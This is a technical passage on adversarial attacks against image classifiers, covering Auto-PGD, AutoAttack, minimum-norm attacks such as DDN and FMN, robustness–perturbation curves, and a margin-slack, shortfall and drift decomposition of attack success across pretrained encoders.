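Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step z and then blends it with the previous movement:

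$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha_t\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^{t}) + 0.25\,(x^{t} - x^{t-1})\big)$$

The second term in the lower formula is the momentum, which steadies the attack while its steps are large. The step size α_t starts at 2ε and can change only at set checkpoints. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the N iterations. Each later interval is shorter than the previous one by 3% of N, down to a minimum of 6% of N. For N = 100, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

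At a checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At step 22, this means 16 steps or fewer.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best point it has found. At ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16 levels and can shrink to an eighth of a level by step 93.

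Auto-PGD's checkpoints scale with N, so the first 25 steps of a 100-step run differ from a 25-step run. The 25-step run reaches its first checkpoint at step 6. The 100-step run keeps its large steps for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Plain PGD with the same start and step size visits the same points in the same order whatever its step limit.

In the comparison on 43 models, every attack ran for 100 iterations from each of five starting points. Auto-PGD achieved a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six PGD variants on 32 models with cross-entropy as the loss, on 37 with the negative of the margin, and on 35 with a new loss called DLR. This comparison is demanding because the best PGD variant could differ for each model. Auto-PGD fell short mainly on the gradient-obscuring defences for which PGD did best with steps of 2ε.

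The average gains were modest, however. Compared with the best single PGD variant, Auto-PGD lowered mean robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00% with cross-entropy and from 50.47% to 48.53% with DLR. Changing Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 5.5 points, far more than switching from PGD to Auto-PGD did with either loss.

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with the sign reversed. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves DLR unchanged but can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish numerically. One defence had 89.48% robust accuracy under 100 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 0.00% with a targeted version of DLR.

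Croce and Hein therefore combined several attacks into AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, in 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
- FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest working perturbation, also in 100 steps for each of nine targets.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. AutoAttack is still a standard measure. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) relies on it and RobustBench to compare defences.

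Other gradient-based attacks can improve on Auto-PGD, too. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) replaces Auto-PGD's update with one that changes direction more, so the attack switches between wrong classes more often during a run. This attack had a higher success rate than Auto-PGD on all but one of 64 RobustBench models. On many of them, a single run beat five runs of Auto-PGD.

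### Does plain PGD beat Auto-PGD?

Doldo and colleagues claim that one long run of PGD often beats several shorter runs of Auto-PGD. On their seven CIFAR models, they compared a single PGD run of up to 500 iterations with five Auto-PGD runs of 100, using cross-entropy for both. PGD reached a lower robust accuracy on five models, and on three of those the gap was about 11 points. Auto-PGD reached a lower robust accuracy on the other two, by 0.5 and 1.2 points.

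We can check this on Carmon2019, because Croce and Hein had attacked it at the same ε. The 2020 figures below are theirs, and the 2025 figures are from Doldo and colleagues.

| Attack on Carmon2019 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = ε/4, cross-entropy | 61.86% | 62.02% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, five runs | 61.47% | 69.35% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, one run | 61.74% | – |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR, nine targets | 59.54% | – |
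| AutoAttack | 59.53% | – |

The PGD results agree to within 0.2 points, even though the 2020 attack used five runs of 100 steps. The Auto-PGD results differ by 7.9 points for what should be the same attack, and a single run in 2020 did much better than five in 2025. The most likely explanation is a fault in the 2025 Auto-PGD test, but Doldo and colleagues used AutoAttack's own code, so the cause isn't obvious. The 11-point gaps come from the same set-up, so relying on them would be unwise until someone repeats the test.

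Implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà and colleagues) scores attacks from 0 to 100 by how close they come, over a range of ε, to the best results of all the tested attacks combined. On ImageNet under an ℓ∞ bound, the original Auto-PGD code with cross-entropy scored 39.1, while the AdvLib version, which uses DLR by default, scored 97. On CIFAR-10 under an ℓ1 bound, the original code scored 90.9 and the ART version about 26. The ART version makes five random starts instead of one, which used up the query limit before the attack could try smaller perturbations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends checking an implementation before trusting its results.

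The benchmark also independently compares the attacks, limiting each to 2,000 forward and backward passes. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, Auto-PGD scored 97.5 and the basic iterative method 94.6. On ImageNet, the basic method scored 98, untargeted Auto-PGD 97, and targeted Auto-PGD 99.2. So a simple iterative attack can match untargeted Auto-PGD on some models, but these scores don't support a lead of 11 points.

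The choice of loss also limits what the 2025 comparison can show. Doldo and colleagues reported only cross-entropy results for Auto-PGD because they saw little difference with DLR. But AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, and on Carmon2019 the attack with that loss alone gave a robust accuracy 2.5 points below their PGD result. They acknowledge that an ensemble of attacks gives somewhat tighter estimates. Their 1,000-step PGD came within 1 point of RobustBench's figures on all but one of the ImageNet models, within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100.

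They also object that the 2020 comparison handicapped PGD, because a run could waste iterations in a cycle instead of restarting. The objection is reasonable, but their own results suggest that the handicap was small. Restarting after each cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points, and on two models the result was slightly worse.

Doldo and colleagues have a stronger case on computation. On R18_ddpm, PGD with cycle detection ran about 208,000 iterations on the images it failed to break, whereas Auto-PGD ran 2.9 million and left accuracy only 1.2 points lower. They therefore recommend running PGD with cycle detection first and using slower attacks only on the images that survive it. This order doesn't make the evaluation less accurate, because an image that PGD has already broken needs no further attack.

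## The smallest budget that works for each input

Instead of fixing ε and counting the steps an attack needs, we can fix the number of steps and look for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. The natural yardstick is the image's minimum distance, which doesn't depend on any attack:

$$\varepsilon^{*}(x) = \min\{\,\|\delta\| : x+\delta \text{ is a valid image that the model misclassifies}\,\}$$

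For an attack that takes N steps, the corresponding quantity is

$$\varepsilon_N(x) = \min\{\,\varepsilon : \text{the } N\text{-step attack succeeds on } x \text{ within } \varepsilon\,\}$$

An attack that succeeds within ε has found a working perturbation no larger than ε, so ε_N(x) is never below ε*(x). Plotting ε_N(x) against N gives a trade-off curve for each input, which shows how much larger ε must be when the attack takes fewer steps. The curve may come down to ε*(x), or it may level off above it because the attack keeps missing the nearest adversarial example.

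### Two trade-off curves

In a made-up example, PGD attacks two images, starting from the original image each time and using α = ε/3. The model is linear around the first image, and ε* is 4 levels. Every step moves each pixel value by ε/3 in the same direction as the step before, so ε must be at least 12 for the attack to succeed in one step, 6 in two steps, and 4 in three. The gradient keeps changing direction around the second image, and that image's row only illustrates a slow decline in the smallest budget that works as steps are added.

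| Steps N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image, ε_N in levels | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second image, ε_N in levels | 40 | 26 | 20 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

At ε = 8, two steps break the first image. The second survives 30 steps, so a 30-step evaluation would count it as robust at that ε even though its minimum distance is at most 6 levels. An attacker could break it in 30 steps by raising ε to 9, or in 10 steps by raising ε to 14. Trading steps for ε makes little difference for the first image, because steps after the third can't bring the required ε below 4 and a larger ε saves at most two steps.

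Both curves end flat, but only the first is known to end at the minimum distance, because the formula for linear models gives ε* exactly. The second image might have an adversarial example at 5 levels that this attack would never find.

### Why a real curve is uneven

An attack either fools the model at a given step or doesn't, so a real curve drops in jumps. The curve can also rise if the code returns the last point instead of the best one, or if a longer run takes a different path from the start, as with α = ε/N or Auto-PGD.

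An attack can also succeed at an ε of 6 levels, fail at 7 and succeed again at 8. A larger ball contains every adversarial example in a smaller one, but changing ε also changes the step size and the point at which projection begins, so the attack may not find them.

Careful record-keeping removes some of this. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues wrap the model in code that monitors every call and saves the smallest perturbation that has worked so far, whatever the attack itself returns. The saved distance therefore never increases during a run. Once an attack has used up its compute budget, the wrapper gives it correct predictions and zero gradients, which stop its progress without crashing it.

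### Grid search and binary search

The most direct way to find ε_N(x) is to try many values of ε on each image. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) did this in *EAD* to compare their own attack fairly with others. Under ℓ∞, they tried every ε from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001 (about a quarter of a level) and recorded the smallest that produced a chosen wrong class. Each try took ten iterations with α = ε/10, or 10,000 gradients per image in total. The search gives ε_10(x) to within a quarter of a level, but ε_10(x) may be well above ε*(x), because a pixel can change by the full ε only if all ten steps move it in the same direction.

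Chen and colleagues ran the same search with a single step. On CIFAR-10, with a randomly chosen target class, ten steps reached the target on every image, at an average of 4.6 levels. One step reached it on only 52.3% of images, at an average of 12 levels among those successes. For almost half the images, one step failed at every ε on the grid, which extended to the full pixel range. On ImageNet, one step succeeded on 3% of the attempts and ten steps on all of them. The trade-off curve for a targeted attack can therefore have no finite value at one step.

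Binary search needs much less computation. For fixed-budget attacks under ℓ∞, Cinà and colleagues start at one level, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success until they have one value that fails and one that works. They then keep testing the midpoint between the two. If an attack needs at least 5.3 levels on some image, the search tests 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125. These ten runs locate the threshold to within a sixteenth of a level.

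Those ten runs share the benchmark's limit of 2,000 queries (forward and backward passes), so each gets about 100 iterations instead of 1,000. The search thus trades iterations for a finer measurement of ε. Losing those iterations makes little difference on many images. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, Auto-PGD with this search tied for first place with DDN, an attack designed to find small perturbations.

Binary search assumes that an attack that fails at one ε will also fail at every smaller ε. If the attack succeeds at 8, fails at 6 and would have succeeded at 5, binary search never tests values below 6, whereas a grid search would find the success at 5.

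The Carlini–Wagner attack, an older alternative, penalizes the size of the perturbation instead of bounding it. It minimizes the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation plus a constant C times a term that is positive until the model errs. The attack fails if C is too small, and the perturbation is larger than necessary if C is too large. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) plots the best C for each of a set of MNIST images, and the values range from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. The attack therefore still needs a search for each image, over C instead of ε. With nine search steps on C, it computed an average of about 36,000 gradients per image on CIFAR-10.

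### Adjusting ε during the run: DDN

The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) of Rony and colleagues changes ε at every iteration, so one run takes the place of a search. It works under ℓ2 and starts with ε = 1. Each iteration does three things:

1. It adds a step of length α to the perturbation, in the direction that raises the loss.
2. It multiplies ε by 1 − γ if the current image fools the model and by 1 + γ if it doesn't, with γ = 0.05.
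3. It rescales the perturbation to length exactly ε and clips the pixels to their valid range.

The value of γ is chosen so that ε can shrink enough to reach the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, which is one level in one value. With rounding, ε must be able to fall from 1 to about 1.5/255, or 0.0059, and 0.95¹⁰⁰ is almost exactly that. When the image alternates between the two sides of the decision boundary, each pair of iterations multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so ε falls by 0.25%.

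On CIFAR-10, 100 iterations of DDN found perturbations with a mean length of 0.150, compared with 0.154 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which used 36,000 gradients. On MNIST, DDN's perturbations were about 4% longer than Carlini–Wagner's.

Running DDN on ImageNet for 1,000 iterations instead of 100 reduced the median perturbation length by only 1%, from 0.323 to 0.319, but reduced the mean by 6%. This is probably because most images' trade-off curves were already flat, while a minority with large distances were still falling. When the attack had to reach the hardest of 100 target classes for each image, the mean fell by 28%, from 1.71 to 1.22.

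### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms (ℓ0 counts the changed values). Their attack, FMN, lowers the margin m directly. It begins each iteration by computing the margin's gradient g at the current image, and then sets ε by one of three rules:

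- If the attack has never fooled the model, ε becomes the size of the current perturbation plus m/‖g‖_q. The second term is the remaining distance to the decision boundary if the model were linear.
- If the attack has fooled the model before but the current image doesn't, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.
- If the current image fools the model, the attack saves the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. It then shrinks ε by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the size of the smallest saved perturbation if that is lower.

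Next, the attack takes a step of ℓ2 length α against the gradient, projects the perturbation into the new ε-ball and clips the pixels. Both γ and α shrink during the run on a cosine schedule:

$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\Big(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\Big)$$

Here k is the current iteration and K the total. Pintor and colleagues start γ at 0.05 or 0.3 and end it at 0.0001.

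The two-pixel image, whose ε* is 10 levels under ℓ∞, illustrates the rules. The example keeps α at 12 levels and γ at 0.05, since neither changes much early in a long run.

| Iteration | ε | Margin after the step | Next change to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.071 | new linear estimate |
| 2 | 11.42 | −0.015 | shrink by 5% |
| 3 | 10.85 | −0.021 | shrink by 5% |
| 4 | 10.30 | −0.015 | shrink by 5% |
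| 5 | 9.79 | 0.011 | grow by 5% |
| 6 | 10.28 | −0.014 | shrink by 5% |

The first estimate of ε is exact because the model is linear. The attack still fails, since its step follows the gradient instead of the gradient's sign and moves the first pixel by only 2.9 levels. The next estimate is too high, and ε then oscillates around 10, with smaller swings as γ shrinks. By the sixth iteration, the smallest perturbation that works is 10.28 levels.

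DDN always rescales the perturbation to length ε, whereas FMN shrinks it only if it lies outside the ε-ball. Pintor and colleagues consider this the main difference, because rescaling at every step hampers the search under norms that favour changing few pixels. FMN also uses the margin loss instead of cross-entropy, needs no initial ε, and lets γ decay. It can start from an image of another class, after a ten-step binary search along the line between that image and the original.

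How soon the attack levels off depends heavily on the norm. On seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, untargeted FMN under ℓ∞ needed only 5 to 22 queries to come within 10% of the perturbation size it reached after 1,000. Under ℓ1 it needed between 21 and 631. (These queries count forward passes only.)

An attack that adapts ε still has other settings that can be tuned for each image. Pintor and colleagues compared the best single configuration for the whole dataset with the best configuration for each image. On a robust MNIST model under ℓ0, per-image settings reduced the median number of changed pixels from 33 to 9. On a robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞, they reduced the median perturbation size only from 0.034 to 0.032. Per-image tuning took 10 to 16 runs on each image, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

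*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2024) automated the tuning for each model. Its version starts with no bound on ε, takes sign steps under ℓ∞, and allows a choice of loss, optimizer and step-size schedule. One schedule cuts the step size separately for each image whose loss has stopped improving. For each combination, a statistical search over 32 trial runs looks for the settings with the smallest median distance. The tuned attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than the better of two Auto-PGD versions on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models. However, Auto-PGD was not tuned for each model, and tuning a single combination took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for one run of FMN.

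Mura and colleagues also timed Auto-PGD with a five-step binary search between 0 and 32 levels. It took about 20 seconds per image to find a distance, and the tuned FMN took about 5.

### From distances to a robustness curve

The distance d(x) found for each input gives the robust accuracy at every ε, as the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[\,d(x) > \varepsilon\,]$$

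This function is the robustness–perturbation curve. Suppose a test set has five images with distances of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 13 levels, where 0 means the model already misclassifies the original. Robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 40% at ε = 4 and 20% at ε = 8. If the image at 6 is the slow one from the earlier table, a ten-step attack would record its distance as 14, and robust accuracy at ε = 8 would appear to be 40%. Every measured distance is an upper bound on ε*(x), so the measured curve is an upper bound on the true one. The distances differ so much because inputs differ in their margins and in the model's gradient and curvature around them.

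The curve is also the basis of the *AttackBench* score. Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image and draw the resulting curve, which reaches zero at some value ε₀. They then compare areas up to ε₀:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

The area A under a curve is the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. For the five images, ε₀ is 13, the best area is 5 and the ten-step attack's area is 6.4, so the ten-step attack's optimality is (10.4 − 6.4)/(10.4 − 5), or 74%. The hardest image determines ε₀, and a larger ε₀ moves all the scores closer to 100%. Two attacks with similar high scores can therefore give noticeably different robust accuracies at a particular ε.

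### Rankings that change with ε

Two models' curves can cross, so that the model that is more robust at one ε is less robust at another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack on 20 defended CIFAR-10 models and 10 defended ImageNet models at ten values of ε, and ranked the models at each value. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

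Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that changed order above the usual reference value of ε, so most of the changes in ranking must occur below it. The ranking at the reference value is still usable for anyone who cares only about that value, but it is a poor guide to which model best withstands smaller perturbations.

Scionis and colleagues propose an index that ranks models by the area under their curves, which avoids choosing an ε. The ranking still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first under ℓ∞ is in the bottom half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. They also acknowledge that an average over all ε can hide that a model is strong against small perturbations but weak against large ones.

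### Dividing queries among attacks

No attack finds the smallest perturbation on every image, so Scionis and colleagues ran several minimum-norm attacks and kept the best result for each image. The attacks included FMN and a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε as it runs. Each attack had up to 1,000 queries per image, again counting forward and backward passes separately. They also ran most of these attacks from five random starts and against the nine most likely wrong classes. They recorded the best distance every ten queries, which gave them a trade-off curve for every image and attack.

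A greedy procedure then divides a total compute budget among the attacks, starting with no queries for any of them. Each round, it raises one attack's allowance to a higher multiple of 100, choosing the increase that adds the most optimality per extra query, averaged over 17 training models. With 4,000 queries under ℓ∞, it gave 800 to FMN, 800 to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 2,400 to Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, mostly for random restarts. Under ℓ1, FMN received only 100 queries for its main run and 200 for restarts, even when the total rose to 12,000, because longer runs rarely found smaller perturbations.

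The remaining 13 models served as a test. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on them.

| Norm | Models with equal or better optimality | Models with equal or lower robust accuracy at the reference ε | Mean robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

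The ensembles have their clearest advantage under ℓ2, where even the 4,000-query version lowered robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack on all 13 models. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at its reference ε and needed less computation, averaging at most 6,691 queries per image on any of these models. The optimality scores are a poor guide to results at a single ε. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack scored 99.55% and the ensemble 99.37%, but robust accuracy was 32.2% under AutoAttack and 33.1% under the ensemble.

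The comparison of whole curves is harder to interpret because it has two problems that the results at the reference ε don't have. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues joined its results at ten values of ε with straight lines. These lie above the true curve wherever it bends upward, which can lower AutoAttack's score. The standard of comparison also comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles.

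Increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised mean optimality on the test models slightly, from 97.8% to 98.9% under ℓ1 and from 99.3% to 99.6% under ℓ∞.

### What the attack frontier leaves open

Scionis and colleagues call the curve drawn from the pool's smallest distances the attack frontier. It is the lowest curve this pool can produce with up to 1,000 queries for each run, and an optimality of 100% means only that an ensemble has matched it. A new attack could lower the frontier on any model, so measured distances close to the frontier aren't necessarily close to ε*(x). The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't faithfully test defences that obscure the gradient.

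This affects a shortcut they recommend for comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is below the established defence's curve after 12,000, they would reject the new defence without further tests, because more queries can only lower its curve. This shows which defence does worse against this ensemble. But the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new defence's curve.

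## Why inputs differ in margin, gradient and curvature

How large a perturbation an input needs depends on its margin, on how steeply the margin falls as the input changes, and on how that slope changes along the way. The exact formula for linear classifiers covers the margin and the slope. For a network, we can put the gradient at the original image in place of the weights and get an estimate of the ε the image needs:

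$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{M}{\|g\|_q}$$

Here M is the margin at the original image, g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels, and q is 1 for an ℓ∞ bound and 2 for an ℓ2 bound. Suppose two images both have a margin of 2, and the absolute gradient values add up to 0.5 per level on one and 0.1 per level on the other. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the first needs a perturbation of about 4 levels and the second about 20.

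Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues derived this estimate in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) because computing the exact distance is intractable for deep networks. They used the estimate in a training loss that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

With more than two classes, the rival class with the highest score may not be the easiest to reach. If one rival trails by 0.5 and the gap closes at 0.05 per level, the estimate is 10 levels. If another trails by 0.8 but the gap closes at 0.1 per level, the estimate is 8 levels. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that accounts for this by computing the estimate for every rival and taking the smallest. The attack moves the image that far, computes new gradients and repeats until the label changes.

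On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. The FGSM test used the smallest single ε that made the model misclassify 90% of the images, so images that needed much less still received the full amount. The comparison also favours DeepFool because it measures perturbations in ℓ2, while FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack.

On some models, the margin alone is a good guide to an input's distance from the decision boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, estimated this distance for 10,000 test images on a range of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. On almost all of the models, the images ranked similarly by margin and by distance, with a correlation of up to 0.86, so differences in gradient and curvature must do little to change the order. The correlation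 was much weaker on two CIFAR-10 models, both trained with methods designed to increase the distance.

### Where the linear estimate fails

Two images can have the same margin and the same gradient and still need different values of ε. Suppose both margins are 0.5 and both initially fall by 0.05 per level, so both estimates are 10 levels. Along the gradient direction, let the margins after t levels be

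$$0.5 - 0.05t - 0.0005t^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 - 0.05t + 0.0005t^2$$

The first input's margin reaches zero at 9.2 levels and the second's at 11.3. Of the quantities measured at the original image, only the curvature distinguishes the two inputs. One more evaluation of the model, at 10 levels, also distinguishes them, because the first margin is −0.05 there and the second is +0.05.

Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, proves a general version of this. The paper is about algorithmic recourse, which tells people how to change their details to reverse an automated decision, but it uses the same calculation, a single step along the gradient whose length is the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. No rule that uses only the score and its gradient can always reach the boundary without sometimes going well past it. For short steps, the sign of the curvature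 along the path determines whether the step reaches the boundary. Across 80 small models, the share of steps that crossed the boundary correlated at 0.985 with the share of inputs whose curvature had the favourable sign.

The estimate also depends on which score the attacker differentiates. For the two-pixel image, the margin gives the true distance to the boundary, 10 levels, while the probability of the correct class minus 0.5 gives 10.4. If the margin were 5 instead of 0.5, the true distance under the same linear classifier would be 100 levels, but the estimate from the probability would be about 1,480, because the softmax flattens the gradient. Yueksel shows that rescalings like this, which leave every decision unchanged, can move the success rate of the single step from 0% to 100% on three tabular datasets.

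On real networks, the linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is usually too low for a step along the gradient. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that it significantly underestimated the distance unless the input was very close to the boundary. Searching along the gradient direction for the point where it crosses the boundary gave a much better approximation.

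Curvature in other directions can have the opposite effect and bring the nearest adversarial example closer. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, analysed this for an ℓ2 bound and two classes, treating the loss as a quadratic function around the image. Let c be the increase in loss needed for an error, and let g now be the gradient of the loss. Let ν be the loss's largest curvature in any direction, and u the direction in which it occurs. A quadratic function that starts with slope s and has curvature ν rises by c over the distance

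$$d(s) = \frac{\sqrt{s^2 + 2\nu c} - s}{\nu}$$

The smallest perturbation that causes an error is at least d(‖g‖) and at most d(|gᵀu|) long.

With c = 1 and a gradient of length 1, the linear estimate is 1. If ν = 4 and gᵀu = 0.43, the distance lies between 0.50 and 0.61, so the linear estimate is too high by at least 60%. (The value 0.43 was the average alignment between gradient and curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.)

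They then trained the same network further on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced its curvature, and attacked both versions at ε = 4 levels:

| Network | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, 7-step PGD | Accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Increasing the attack from one step to 20 made the curved network misclassify another 37.8% of the images and the flatter one another 4.1%. Extra iterations therefore help the attack much more where the gradient changes quickly.

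### Margin slack, shortfall and drift

The margin-drop decomposition of Huang and colleagues separates these effects for each image. Its unit, as before, is the predicted drop L = ε‖g‖_q. Let D₁ be the actual drop in margin after one full step, and D_N the largest drop that either the N-step attack or the single step achieves. Huang and colleagues measure every margin against one fixed rival, the class that scores second at the original image. The three terms are then

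$$\lambda = \frac{M}{L}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{L - D_1}{L}, \qquad \rho = \frac{D_N - D_1}{L}$$

The margin slack λ is the linear estimate ε̂ divided by the current ε, since M/(ε‖g‖_q) = ε̂/ε. An image with λ = 2 would need twice the current ε if the model were linear. The one-step shortfall κ is negative when the single step does better than predicted, which happened in only 7% of the study's measurements. The drift ρ is the iterative attack's gain over the single step. It can't be negative because D_N is never smaller than D₁.

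Rearranging the definitions gives M = λL, D₁ = (1 − κ)L and D_N = (1 − κ + ρ)L. The margin left after the attack is therefore

$$M - D_N = L\,(\lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho)$$

Since L is positive, the image survives exactly when λ + κ − 1 − ρ is above zero. This is an accounting identity, so it holds for any network and any attack. It can't be used to predict an attack's outcome, because ρ is known only after the attack has run.

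Whereas the iteration count affects only ρ, changing ε affects all three terms, because L is proportional to ε. Doubling ε halves λ exactly. For κ, a second-order expansion gives

$$\kappa \approx \frac{\delta^{T}H\delta}{2L}$$

where δ is the single step and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin. The numerator grows with ε² and the denominator with ε, so κ grows roughly in proportion to ε while ε is small. Drift has no such formula, because it depends on what the attack finds in the larger ball.

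### Three illustrative inputs

The table compares three made-up images, A, B and C, at the same ε. C's drift is the same after 10 steps as after 200. The last column gives the smallest ε at which the attack would succeed, as a multiple of the current ε, if κ and ρ didn't change with ε. Setting the remaining margin to zero gives this multiple as λ/(1 + ρ − κ).

| Image and attack | λ | κ | ρ | λ + κ − 1 − ρ | Multiple of ε needed |
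|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one step | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.67 |
| B, 10 steps | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.36 |
| B, 200 steps | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.88 |
| C, 200 steps | 2.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.27 |

A single step breaks input A, so further iterations are unnecessary. The 200-step attack breaks B, but 10 steps are not enough. An attacker limited to 10 steps could break B by raising ε by 36%. C has a large margin relative to its gradient and almost no drift, so more iterations barely help, and the attacker needs about 2.3 times the ε to break it.

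Keeping κ and ρ constant is a simplification. If B's shortfall grows in proportion to ε, it rises from 0.40 to about 0.55 when ε rises by 36%. B's remaining margin after 10 steps is then about 0.15 instead of zero, so B survives unless drift has also grown by at least that amount. C could need more or less than 2.3 times the ε, depending on whether shortfall or drift grows faster.

### Survival after 10 and 200 steps

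Huang and colleagues froze 42 pretrained encoders and trained a linear classifier on top of each, using 100 ImageNet classes. In the main tests, they attacked every encoder at an ℓ2 bound of 0.25 using the same 994 images, of which each encoder classified between 851 and 975 correctly.

ViT-B/16, which withstood the 10-step attack on most images but not the 200-step one, behaves like a collection of Bs. DINO ViT-S/16 has few such images. Their median drift after 10 steps already differed:

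| Encoder | Median drift after 10 steps | Survival lost between 10 and 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 2.0 points |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 15.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.57 | 30.5 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 51.7 points |
| Swin-B | 0.94 | 45.4 points |

This drift had a correlation of 0.81 with the later loss across the 42 encoders. Many of the encoders are closely related, and when Huang and colleagues allowed for that, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 0.95. The correlation was 0.88 on 11 further encoders and 0.82 under an ℓ∞ bound. It fell to 0.58 when the gain over the single step was not divided by L, so the size of the gradient matters too. Median slack had a correlation of −0.02, which made it as uninformative as survival after 10 steps.

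Drift is therefore useful for deciding which models to attack for longer. Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 points. They included all 11 encoders with the highest drift, but only 5 of the 11 with the highest 10-step survival. Choosing 11 at random would find 4 or 5 of the 17.

Survival after 10 steps is uninformative partly because shortfall and drift can cancel. If two images have the same slack, one with κ = ρ = 0.1 and the other with κ = ρ = 0.9, they have the same remaining margin. But on the second image, the single step did poorly and the iterative attack has already recovered a lot, so it may well recover more.

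To test this, Huang and colleagues selected images on DeiT3 ViT-B/16 with λ between 1 and 4 and with ρ within 0.1 of κ. Of the images with low shortfall and low drift, 11 of 12 (91.7%) survived 200 steps, compared with 6 of 18 (33.3%) of those with high shortfall and high drift. The direction of the effect is credible, but its size is very uncertain because the samples are small and the range allowed for λ is wide enough that the two groups could still differ in slack.

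A larger test supports this. On five encoders, Huang and colleagues took images that had survived 200 steps and attacked them again with 500. The longer attack broke none of the 478 images with low shortfall and low drift, but 79 of the 283 with high values of both. The researchers didn't match these groups on slack, so some of the 79 may have broken because they had little margin left.

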